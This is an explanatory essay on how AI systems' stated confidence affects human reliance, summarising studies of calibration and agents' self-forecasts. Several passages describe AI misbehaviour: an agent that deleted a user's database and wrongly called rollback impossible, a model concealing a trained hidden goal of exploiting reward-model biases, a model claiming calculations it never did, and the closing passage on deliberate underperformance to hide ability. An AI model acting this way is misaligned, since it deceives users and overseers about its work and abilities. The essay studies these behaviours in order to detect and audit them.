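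Smaller errors in stated confidence also change what people do. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify the American city in a photograph. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60, 70 or 80 per cent, depending on the group.

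| | Calibrated AI (70%) | Overconfident AI (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of adopting the AI's advice | 57% | 70% |
| Misuse rate (adopting wrong advice) | 28% | 41% |
| Gain in accuracy from the AI's help | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Trust in the AI's overall capability (average rating) | 5.19 | 5.22 |

Ten extra points of confidence thus reduced the benefit of the AI's help by more than a third. Only 26 per cent of participants with the overconfident AI recognised its overconfidence. Their stated trust was no higher than that of the calibrated group, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the harm. Underconfidence was similarly harmful, because participants rejected more correct advice and gained only 6.5 points.

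An AI's displayed confidence can also affect how sure people are of their own decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. Whether its advice was correct made about half as much difference. A supervisor affected this way might feel sure about a run and see less reason to look for other evidence.

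None of these experiments reproduces the case in the calculation, where a report stopped being informative. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) summarises a closer match, a study by Chiang and Yin in which people relied on an AI more for cases unlike its training data, where it performed worse. That is the same kind of error as the supervisor's 0.29, though the summary doesn't explain why it happened.

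### Stated confidence against observed performance

There is also evidence that people judge a machine mainly by what it does. In the crater experiment, participants rated a robot that drove well about one standard deviation more reliable and capable than one that drove erratically. Computed reports raised those ratings only slightly, and not to a statistically significant degree. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) likewise found that success in construction-style tasks raised trust quickly and failure lowered it sharply.

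*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) describes an earlier study by Ingram and colleagues in which trust in an image classifier depended largely on its accuracy, and displaying its confidence did not increase trust. The 2025 researchers suspected that the displayed confidence had been too poor to help. They compared two classifiers that were both right 80 per cent of the time, one of them trained to estimate when it was wrong. Trust in that classifier was about 40 per cent higher, and team performance was about 5 per cent better. But each of the two rounds had only eight participants. They also saw the classifier's result after every image, and a supervisor does not get that feedback before approving a run.

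These findings are compatible with the experiments on false confidence. In the crater experiment, participants' stated trust depended on the driving, but they decided who should drive based on the report. A supervisor may likewise base a general opinion of the truck on its deliveries but decide about this morning's run based on this morning's report. Years of good deliveries could then make a false report more persuasive.

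Confident errors can also make people withdraw trust. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had participants bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI had answered a question correctly. They saw its stated confidence before each bet and the result afterwards. One group got 60 questions with reasonably calibrated confidence. Another got ten such questions, then five that the AI answered confidently but wrongly, then another 45 with reasonably calibrated confidence.

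After the five errors, the second group bet about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 in the first group. The second group was also worse at judging when the AI was right (78 per cent against 89), and its earnings rose by 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. Its bets remained lower until the end. A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets. When the errors were only in mathematics or only in trivia, people also bet less on the other subject, though the drop was smaller.

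Betting less was costly because the AI had gone back to normal. If the confident errors had continued, it would have been the right response. The supervisor faces the same uncertainty after a few captures, since the gang may have left or may still be waiting in ambush. With a truck, it is also harder to call it a mistake when distrust spreads from one subject to another. An ambush on one road gives little reason to doubt the steering, but it does give reason to suspect that other roads are unsafe.

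### Can operators learn to discount a report?

With enough feedback, people can learn to correct for some kinds of overconfidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 participants 50 rounds of a guessing game. An AI stated which of two colours had more dots, with a confidence percentage, and participants judged whether it was right, then immediately learned the result. The colours always had equal numbers of dots, so the percentage was the only useful clue.

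The overconfident AI was typically about 88 per cent confident when right and 50 per cent when wrong. In the first ten rounds, participants accepted 62 per cent of its wrong answers. In the last ten, they accepted only 19 per cent, and 87 per cent of their judgements were correct. In effect, they had learned to distrust answers in which the AI's confidence was below about 75 per cent.

This kind of overconfidence is easy to correct because the AI's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones. After the change, the truck's reports barely separate successes from failures. If it reports "confident" before 90 per cent of successes and 80 per cent of failures, operators can't recover the lost information by reading the word more strictly, and they should ignore the reports almost completely.

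People found it harder to abandon the assumption that higher confidence means better answers. When Li and Steyvers made the AI right more often at low confidence than at high, 44 per cent of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in each of the other groups.

Feedback was also decisive in experiments with language models. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a model that argued for an assigned answer. With feedback after each conversation, people followed consistently accurate assistants 67 per cent of the time and consistently wrong ones 21 per cent. Without feedback, they followed the accurate assistants 38 per cent of the time and the wrong ones 48 per cent, and the researchers concluded that a helpful history gave an assistant no advantage.

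Even with feedback, the learning was incomplete. In the first experiment, which had 123 participants, an assistant that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations still persuaded 61 per cent of people on a fifth question. The researchers had chosen a question each person felt unsure about, and a supervisor who can't see the road is in a similar position. Fluent argument may partly explain why the assistant was still persuasive. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

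Jones and colleagues had instructed their model to mislead, and participants could not tell whether its errors were deliberate. Those with the always-wrong assistant recognised that it was often wrong, but rated "it made mistakes" and "someone told it to argue for a wrong answer" about equally likely as explanations. An operator who notices that a machine's reports are unreliable may therefore not know whether to call an engineer to fix the model or an auditor to check for deception.

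Operators learn much more slowly when failures are rare. Li and Steyvers's participants each saw about 25 wrong answers in roughly nine minutes, and a bad judgement cost them one cent. A supervisor whose truck fails once in 100 runs would need about 2,500 runs to see as many failures, and would lose a load of doughnuts with each one.

A careful supervisor could learn from fewer failures. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that conditions have changed as in the table. Under the new conditions, 80 per cent of failures follow a confident report, compared with 20 per cent under the old ones. If the overall failure rate is unchanged, the first failure after a confident report raises the probability of a change to 31 per cent, the second to 64 and the third to 88. At one failure in 50 runs, though, three failures take 150 runs on average.

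*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that outcome feedback generally increased people's trust over time, but that trust fell immediately after relying on the AI had backfired. A supervisor who sees 49 deliveries for every capture will probably come to trust the truck's reports more, even if they give almost no warning of captures. The truck's success rate may justify high trust in it, but that trust is no reason to cancel fewer runs when there is other evidence of an ambush.

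Practice with recorded runs could help, because a trainer can include as many failures as needed at no further cost. The supervisor would learn what the software reports before known kinds of failure, but would get no practice with kinds that the recordings don't include.

### What a report could add

From the word "confident" alone, the supervisor has to guess which column of the table applies. The report could include the conditions under which it holds, for instance that the gang chases trucks and does not lie in ambush. A supervisor who has heard otherwise would then know to disregard the report. It could also list what the software did not check, such as the tunnel without sensors, so the supervisor knows where to send someone to look.

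A record of past reports and outcomes would supply the rates for this calculation. It should give separately the share of successes and the share of failures that followed a confident report. A combined figure, such as "82 per cent of confident runs succeeded", is correct only while half of all runs succeed. If the supervisor knows that a new route is harder and starts from a 0.3 probability of success, the separate rates of 90 and 20 per cent give a probability of 0.66 after a confident report, while the combined figure would still give 0.82.

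The record must also include enough failures to estimate how often they follow a confident report. If 8 of 40 failures followed one, the true rate is probably between 10 and 35 per cent, and the right belief, starting from 0.5, lies between 0.72 and 0.90. If 1 of 5 did, the rate could be from about 4 to 62 per cent, and the belief from 0.59 to 0.96. A very reliable truck would therefore have the least informative record of how it reports before failures. A record from before the ambushes gives the wrong rates, however long it is.

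People do respond to some qualifications. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), participants saw medical predictions with a score based on distribution shift. They trusted low-scored predictions less and were less willing to base a medical decision on them. A validity warning is meant to produce this response, but a wrong score would produce it just as strongly.

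In the kitchen-robot study by Sheidlower and colleagues, 84 per cent of participants found the robot's success rate on a similar task useful, and 71 per cent found descriptions of how it had failed at such a task useful. Neither significantly improved their predictions, but the robot's own estimate did. Nineteen participants said that the value of past performance depended on how similar the tasks were, and one said they would ignore a record from a dissimilar task and "just use my gut". The researchers didn't test the effect of showing participants how the robot's earlier estimates compared with outcomes, which an operator needs to know to judge the next estimate.

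Li, Yang and colleagues tested a direct warning in a second experiment with another 126 people. During ten practice photographs, participants learned whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated. They also got feedback on each answer and on the AI's overall accuracy. Of those with the overconfident AI, 74 per cent recognised its overconfidence, up from 26 per cent, and the misuse rate fell from 41 to 32 per cent.

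But they also rejected more correct advice. They adopted the AI's advice only 46 per cent of the time, less often than people with a calibrated AI, and their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not significantly more than the 7.2 without the warning. They should have subtracted about ten points from each percentage, but they also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before. Participants got the warning and the feedback together, so we can't tell which caused the overcorrection.

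Explaining why a machine is unsure may not change how much people rely on it. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues asked 130 people to correct software that labelled pictures of cats and dogs. The software made five errors in every set of 15 and marked each error as low-confidence. One group saw errors on squirrels and other animals that the software had never learned to label, while the other saw errors on cats and dogs.

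Participants in the squirrel group felt they understood the software better, but were no more willing to rely on it. They also corrected slightly fewer errors, 4.25 per set compared with 4.57. The researchers suggest complacency as one explanation, but warn that such a small difference could be due to chance. Some participants ignored the marks. One noticed that the software was wrong only when its confidence was low, yet "ended up checking all the pictures anyway". The extra checking was unnecessary in this experiment, but it would have been sensible if the software had labelled some other animal a cat with high confidence.

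Evidence on language models is mixed. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises earlier work in which simple, persistent disclaimers could be effective, while marking uncertain words reduced overreliance but did not reliably help people rely on the model at the right times. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), however, marking uncertainty on words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often. Studies also differ in what they measure. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) examined how risk messages affect people's trust and their certainty about when to use a model, and left open whether they then used it more appropriately.

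*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* also tested a display that marked uncertainty in the relations within an answer. People who saw it clicked fewer links, made fewer web searches, and said they relied more on the AI and its uncertainty information. They did not agree with the AI more often, but they had less independent evidence for their decisions. A list of unchecked conditions could have the same effect on the supervisor. If the list names only the tunnel, the supervisor might stop asking the drivers what they have seen on the other roads.

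## Whether more capable agents give more trustworthy self-reports

An operator can do little with a report that is as confident before failures as before successes. More capable machines might give better reports. Most of the recent evidence on this comes from AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps by running commands and reading the results. Greater capability could improve three separate things:

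- the agent's model, meaning how accurately it represents the world and its own abilities;
- ranking, meaning whether the agent gives higher probabilities to tasks it will complete than to tasks it will fail;
- calibration, meaning whether its stated probabilities match how often it succeeds.

Researchers usually measure ranking with AUROC, the probability that the agent gave a randomly chosen completed task a higher number than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

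An agent can be more confident before its successes than before its failures and still be badly calibrated. Suppose an agent fails half its tasks and states 99 per cent confidence before every success and 95 per cent before every failure. Its reports rank the tasks perfectly but are overconfident by 47 points on average. An operator with a record of the agent's past results could still use the reports by treating 95 per cent as a warning. If the agent stated 50 per cent every time instead, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its reports would be useless for choosing between tasks.

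Calibration can also improve while the reports stay the same. An agent that always reports 90 per cent confidence is 40 points overconfident if it succeeds half the time, and perfectly calibrated once it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. It has become better at the tasks but no better at predicting which ones it will fail.

### Forecasts before a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance.

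The researchers then ordered the models in each family by general ability. More capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident and tended to rank tasks better, but the GPT and Llama families showed no trend in either respect. Most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several GPT and Llama models.

The large model has a clearer advantage in a comparison of small and large models. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested two models with 9 billion parameters and one, GLM-5.2, with 744 billion on tasks such as repairing software and configuring servers. Each model estimated its chance of success five times from the task description alone, then attempted the task 32 times. In the table, the average forecast is the success rate plus the reported overconfidence.

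| Benchmark and model | Success rate | Average forecast | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier: GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 points |
| Easier: Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
| Easier: Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 points |
| Harder: GLM-5.2 | 62% | 77% | 15 points |
| Harder: Tmax-9B | 32% | 56% | 24 points |
| Harder: Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 63% | 41 points |

GLM-5.2 is much less overconfident on average than Qwen3.5-9B, but only because it succeeds more often. On the easier benchmark, its success rate is 31 points higher and its forecasts are 6 points higher. Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for this kind of work, is a better example of improved forecasting. It succeeds more often than the original but forecasts slightly less success.

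The Brier scores support the same reading. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 and the small models scored about 0.30 and 0.40 (lower is better). All three would have scored better if they had stated their own average success rate before every task. GLM-5.2 would have scored 0.20, and each small model about 0.25.

In a task involving a server that authenticates users, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88 per cent chance of success. GLM-5.2 completed it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts did reflect some of its limits, since it forecast 18 per cent for another task that it completed only once. Suvarna and colleagues did not measure how well the forecasts ranked the tasks overall.

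### Ranking and calibration in newer models

On harder programming work, self-reports are nearly uninformative. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 tasks whose solutions change, on average, about 107 lines of code across four files. One copy of a model wrote the solution, and other copies estimated its chance of passing the tests. One estimated before the work started, another reviewed the finished code, and a third was told to look for bugs before estimating.

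| Model | Success rate | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Seeing the finished code did not improve the ranking scores, which fell from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude. With only 100 tasks, none of these drops is statistically significant, but the direction is the same in all three models. The researchers suggest that plausible-looking code distracts the reviewer from the task's difficulty. In one case, the estimate before the work was 45 per cent because the model might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing tidy code, the reviewer gave an estimate of 82 per cent, but the code failed.

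Searching for bugs lowered every model's estimates. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for working and failing code (11 and 12 points), so its ranking did not improve. Simply rescaling its ordinary estimates would have cut the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 after the search. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for failing code than for working code, which suggests that the search found some real faults, though the difference could be due to chance.

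The newest models in these studies appear in *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which had eight models control a character in simulated homes and offices through 100 tasks, such as finding and eating bread and then lying down. The simulator sometimes interfered, for instance by making the character drop an object. Before starting, each model listed the requirements it would meet and stated the probability that its list was exactly right. In most of these forecasts, the models predicted almost complete success.

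| Model | Ranking score before the task | Calibration error, in points | Error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.87 | 35 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.74 | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.77 | 34 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.76 | 26 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.80 | 34 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.72 | 49 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.81 | 55 | 13 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.77 | 40 | 10 |

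Ranking is well above chance for every model, but calibration is poor for almost all of them. The two are largely unrelated here. DeepSeek had the worst calibration and the second-best ranking, while Terra had the best calibration and the second-worst ranking. DeepSeek's raw numbers would be more misleading than Terra's, but an operator who keeps records could correct them more easily. Yang and colleagues fitted a rescaling curve to results on some tasks and tested it on others, and the error fell for all eight models. The tasks were of the same kind, though, and a curve fitted on familiar work may fail on unfamiliar work, as it did for the image networks tested on blurred photographs.

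Models that did better on the tasks also tended to judge their current progress more accurately, though task performance was less closely linked to the accuracy of their forecasts of the final outcome. Terra and Haiku completed more tasks than Sol and Sonnet, the nominally stronger models in their families, and judged both progress and outcomes more accurately. "More capable" therefore has to mean more capable at the task in question, since a model's place in its maker's range is a poor guide to that. The eight models tested did not include the strongest that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered by the end of 2026, so the results don't show how those models would rank or how well calibrated they would be.

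Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, warns that a good ranking score pooled over many tasks can mislead, because it mixes foresight with differences in difficulty and in how far the agent has got. An agent that stated 95 per cent for every easy task and 60 per cent for every hard one would rank well overall without ever noticing that a particular run was going wrong. *EmbodiedMonitor* therefore also scores ranking within single runs. When the models judged whether their latest action had brought progress, Terra scored 0.82, Haiku 0.54 and Gemini 0.50, no better than guessing.

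### Estimates during a task

In another experiment by Barkan and colleagues, agents' estimates of their chance of success did not reliably improve as they worked, even though they were learning more about the task. Ten models gave a new estimate after every command they ran, over 499 software repairs with up to 70 commands each. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. Their confidence rose quickly in runs that would succeed, but it also rose slowly in runs that would fail, and by the later steps their estimates were worse at ranking successful runs above failed ones than at the start. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

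Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence fall instead. A copy of Claude Opus 4.5 that watched the work in progress estimated the chance of success, on average, at 58 per cent a quarter of the way through, 37 per cent at the halfway point and 17 per cent at three quarters. The true rate was 27 per cent, so by the halfway point the average error had shrunk from 31 points to 10. But the estimates fell further for runs that succeeded (46 points) than for runs that failed (38 points), and the ranking score dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Claude was becoming less able to tell good runs from bad ones, although an operator who looked only at the average would have concluded that its assessments were improving.

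*EmbodiedMonitor* found that models forecast the final result more accurately as a task went on, but judged their current progress less accurately. Late in a task, they overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 points. These small errors carried into their forecasts. When a model wrongly reported progress and revised its forecast at the same point, its predicted completion rose by 31 points on average and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.

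Some agents make better decisions after experiencing failure. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each earning $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, and chose the contracts so that each model could complete half of them. The models saw the results of the contracts they accepted. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and earned almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. It had become more selective, though it was hardly better at telling which contracts it could complete. Every model still predicted a success rate above 50 per cent at the end. Greater general ability did not always help, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

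### When a language model misdescribes itself

These studies compare numbers with outcomes, so they cannot show what kind of self-model produced the numbers. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes what happens inside one of the company's Claude models when it adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum, and another works out its last digit. A number in the low or middle nineties that ends in 5 must be 95. But when a user asks how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

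Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it. A test of addition would never expose the error in the model's description of its method, because the answer is right. The description could still mislead someone who wanted to know how the model was likely to fail. A person who forgets to carry gets an answer that is ten too low, while a model whose rough estimate is off might be wrong by ten in either direction, even on sums that need no carrying.

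The same work identifies a more direct cause of overconfidence. By default, the model declines to answer factual questions. When it recognises a name, such as Michael Jordan's, an internal signal for familiar names suppresses this default and lets it answer. If the name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person, the signal can still suppress the refusal, and the model makes something up. Artificially activating the signal made the model consistently answer that Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise, plays chess. In effect, the model's self-assessment relies on familiarity as a sign of knowledge, which is usually accurate but occasionally causes serious errors.

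An agent can also be wrong about what its tools can do. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that a Replit coding agent had deleted his database and then told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. Lemkin said he tried one and it worked. This is one user's account of one exchange, so it can't show how often such errors occur, but it does show that a false report can be harmful by being too pessimistic, because a user who believed it would have given up on recoverable data.

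*EmbodiedMonitor* records a similar error under controlled conditions. The simulator made a character drop a piece of bread. The model controlling the character saw an empty hand, inferred that the character had eaten the bread and reported progress with 88 per cent confidence. The bread was visible on the floor, and the hunger reading the model received as text had not changed.

Kaddour and colleagues cite a later paper, Lindsey's 2026 *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, as evidence that language models have a limited but functional awareness of their internal states. This finding is compatible with the addition case, since a model may detect some of its internal states and still describe others by repeating what people usually say.

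### The argument that capability makes reports safer

The optimistic argument is that a more capable agent leaves fewer causes out of its model, so it makes fewer confident but false reports, and that it is better at checking its own work before it reports. For example, a truck whose model includes ambushes will not issue a false report about them.

Agents' performance has clearly improved. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that the longest horizon on software tasks rose from about five hours in January 2026 to about 12 hours by early March. An agent can fail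 at any step of a task, so agents that complete longer tasks must be making fewer errors per hour of work. Their self-models may not have improved at the same rate, because an agent can perform well with a false picture of how it works, as the addition case shows.

There is also good evidence that stronger models check work better. Suvarna and colleagues gave each model the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at a task and had it pick the one most likely to have succeeded. On the easier benchmark, a random choice would have been right 42 per cent of the time and a perfect judge 85 per cent. GLM-5.2 reached 65 per cent, closing about half the gap between random choice and a perfect judge. The small models reached 54 and 55 per cent, closing less than a third of it.

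The advantage nearly disappears when a strong model judges its own attempts at hard tasks, which is the case that matters most for self-reports. On the harder benchmark, GLM-5.2 gained 52 per cent of the possible improvement when choosing among its own attempts. Tmax-9B, with about an eightieth as many parameters, gained 47 per cent when choosing among those same attempts. One likely reason is that a strong model's failures look more like successes.

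Asking several strong models does not correct for overconfidence. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, three models predicted before the work began whether it would pass. They agreed on 87 per cent of tasks, but only 13 per cent of those agreements were correct, because the models shared the same optimism. When they searched the finished code for bugs, they agreed on only 44 per cent of tasks, but 38 per cent of those agreements were correct.

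### The argument that the remaining errors get worse

According to the pessimistic argument, more capable agents fail less often, but people give them harder tasks and rely on them more, and fewer people can tell whether the results are right. The harm then depends on the number of tasks, the share that fail and the share of failures that nobody catches.

Suppose an agent does 100 tasks and fails 30, and reviewers miss one failure in ten. Three bad results get through. A better agent fails only 10, but its work is so advanced that reviewers miss half of them, and five get through. If its good record persuades the operator to give it 1,000 tasks, 50 get through. More bad results get through only if the number of tasks and the share of missed failures, taken together, rise faster than the failure rate falls. This isn't guaranteed, because if reviewers missed only two failures in ten, two bad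 results per 100 tasks would get through, down from three.

Harder tasks did increase overconfidence in Suvarna and colleagues' tests, but only slightly. All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark by less than their success rates fell, so their overconfidence grew by 2 or 3 points, far less than the differences between models. The larger risk is that operators keep choosing tasks near the limit of an agent's ability. GLM-5.2 was better calibrated because its success rate was high. If operators moved it to tasks that it completed only half the time, and its average forecast stayed at the 77 per cent it gave on the harder benchmark, it would be 27 points overconfident, more than Tmax-9B was on either benchmark.

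METR's difficulties support the premise that results get harder to verify, because better models' scores depended more on the analyst's choices. The 12-hour horizon that Cotra reported for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could complete nearly all of METR's tasks, and for many of the longest ones METR had guessed how long a person would need instead of timing anyone. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent but affected older models less.

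*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the horizons were much less certain than the speed of improvement. For some tasks, no human attempt had succeeded. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. There is little doubt that the agents are improving quickly, but an operator needs to know how difficult a task a given agent can handle, and that remains considerably uncertain.

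Checking one result is different from measuring an agent's general ability, however. A program that takes an expert a week to write may come with tests that run in a minute, so an operator has less need to rely on the agent's own report. Work that requires judgement is harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff could recognise a useless test because they design such tests themselves, but many operators would lack comparable expertise.

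All four studies of confidence used tasks that a program can score, by running tests on code or reading the state of a simulator. Kaddour and colleagues note that overconfidence may look different where success is ambiguous or subjective. Operators most need a competence report when they can't quickly check the result, and none of these studies measured how well calibrated agents are on such work.

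The premise about reliance has the least direct support. People do act on stated confidence, and they have few chances to learn when to discount it if failures are rare, but the studies here did not follow operators as their agents improved. More reliance is also the right response to an agent that fails less often. It becomes a problem when an operator accepts an agent's reports about one kind of work because the agent has a good record on a different, checkable kind.

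Agents may also rely on their own reports. Barkan and colleagues found that the models made roughly rational decisions about contracts given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high, which made the decisions worse. An agent free to choose its own tasks would act on the same error before anyone had read the report.

### Mistaken or insincere

When an agent says it is 92 per cent confident of success and then fails, its internal estimate may have been 92 per cent and wrong. The estimate may also have been 40 per cent, and the agent may have stated a higher number to win approval. Suppose an operator gives the second explanation a probability of 5 per cent. If a mistaken agent and an insincere one are equally likely to state 92 per cent and then fail, Bayes' rule leaves that probability at 5 per cent, so the failure gives the operator no evidence about why the report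 was false.

Errors that mostly favour the agent don't show that it is dishonest either, because honest optimism would produce the same pattern. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, 62 per cent of the success estimates for failing work were 70 per cent or higher, while only 11 per cent of those for successful work were below 30 per cent.

With the doughnut truck, an auditor can compare the number on the screen with the number from the rollouts. A language model has no such separate record, and it may have no single internal estimate to compare with what it says. Gemini 3 Pro's average forecast of 99 per cent might reflect a false estimate, a concealed one or a habit of expressing certainty. To tell these apart, an auditor needs evidence that would be more likely under one explanation than another.

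An agent's choices are one source of evidence about whether its self-reports are sincere. A model that gives itself a 90 per cent chance of success should expect to gain 80 cents on average from a contract that pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure. If it repeatedly declined such contracts, its stated confidence would clearly not be guiding its decisions. Barkan and colleagues found instead that stated confidence strongly predicted which contracts a model accepted, which is evidence that these models were mistaken rather than insincere. The test is imperfect, because caution can look like insincerity. Claude Sonnet 3.5 turned down about half the contracts while predicting success on most of them, which the researchers attribute to risk aversion. An agent could also pass the test by matching its choices to a false report.

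Auditors could test whether incentives affect an agent's report by asking for the same estimate twice, once when a high number wins the agent more work and once when it brings no benefit. A mistaken agent has no reason to give different answers. But wording alone can shift an estimate, as the instruction to search for bugs did by 12 to 15 points. The auditors would also need to measure how much the answers vary when they rephrase the question without changing the incentive.

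They could also find out what information the agent had. If someone pointed out the bread on the floor, a mistaken model should withdraw its claim that the character had eaten it. In Lemkin's case, the useful evidence would be in the agent's logs and instructions. An agent that had read how to restore the database and then denied that it was possible would be much more suspect than one that guessed without any information about the feature.

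Evidence from inside the model is potentially the strongest. Anthropic studied a version of Claude whose training had given it a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of the automated systems that score a model's answers during training. The model tended not to reveal the goal when asked, but the researchers found signs of it in the network's internal activity. This kind of mismatch between a model's internal state and its statements would indicate insincerity.

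Another of Anthropic's examples fits neither category well. When the researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. Anthropic compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitting, which is answering without caring whether the answer is true. Claude may still have done the calculation, because the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. It also took a person several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words, and an agent's record of one long task can run to many thousands of words.

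Better self-knowledge would help an insincere agent as well as an honest one. Suppose an agent wants to hide its ability by getting exactly 50 of 100 test questions right. It expects to succeed on 90 per cent of the questions it attempts, so it attempts about 56 and deliberately fails the rest. If its true success rate is 60 per cent, it gets only about 33 right. Barkan and colleagues argue that current models would undershoot by enough for evaluators to notice. A model that judged its own abilities accurately would hit the target, and its score would look like an honest result.
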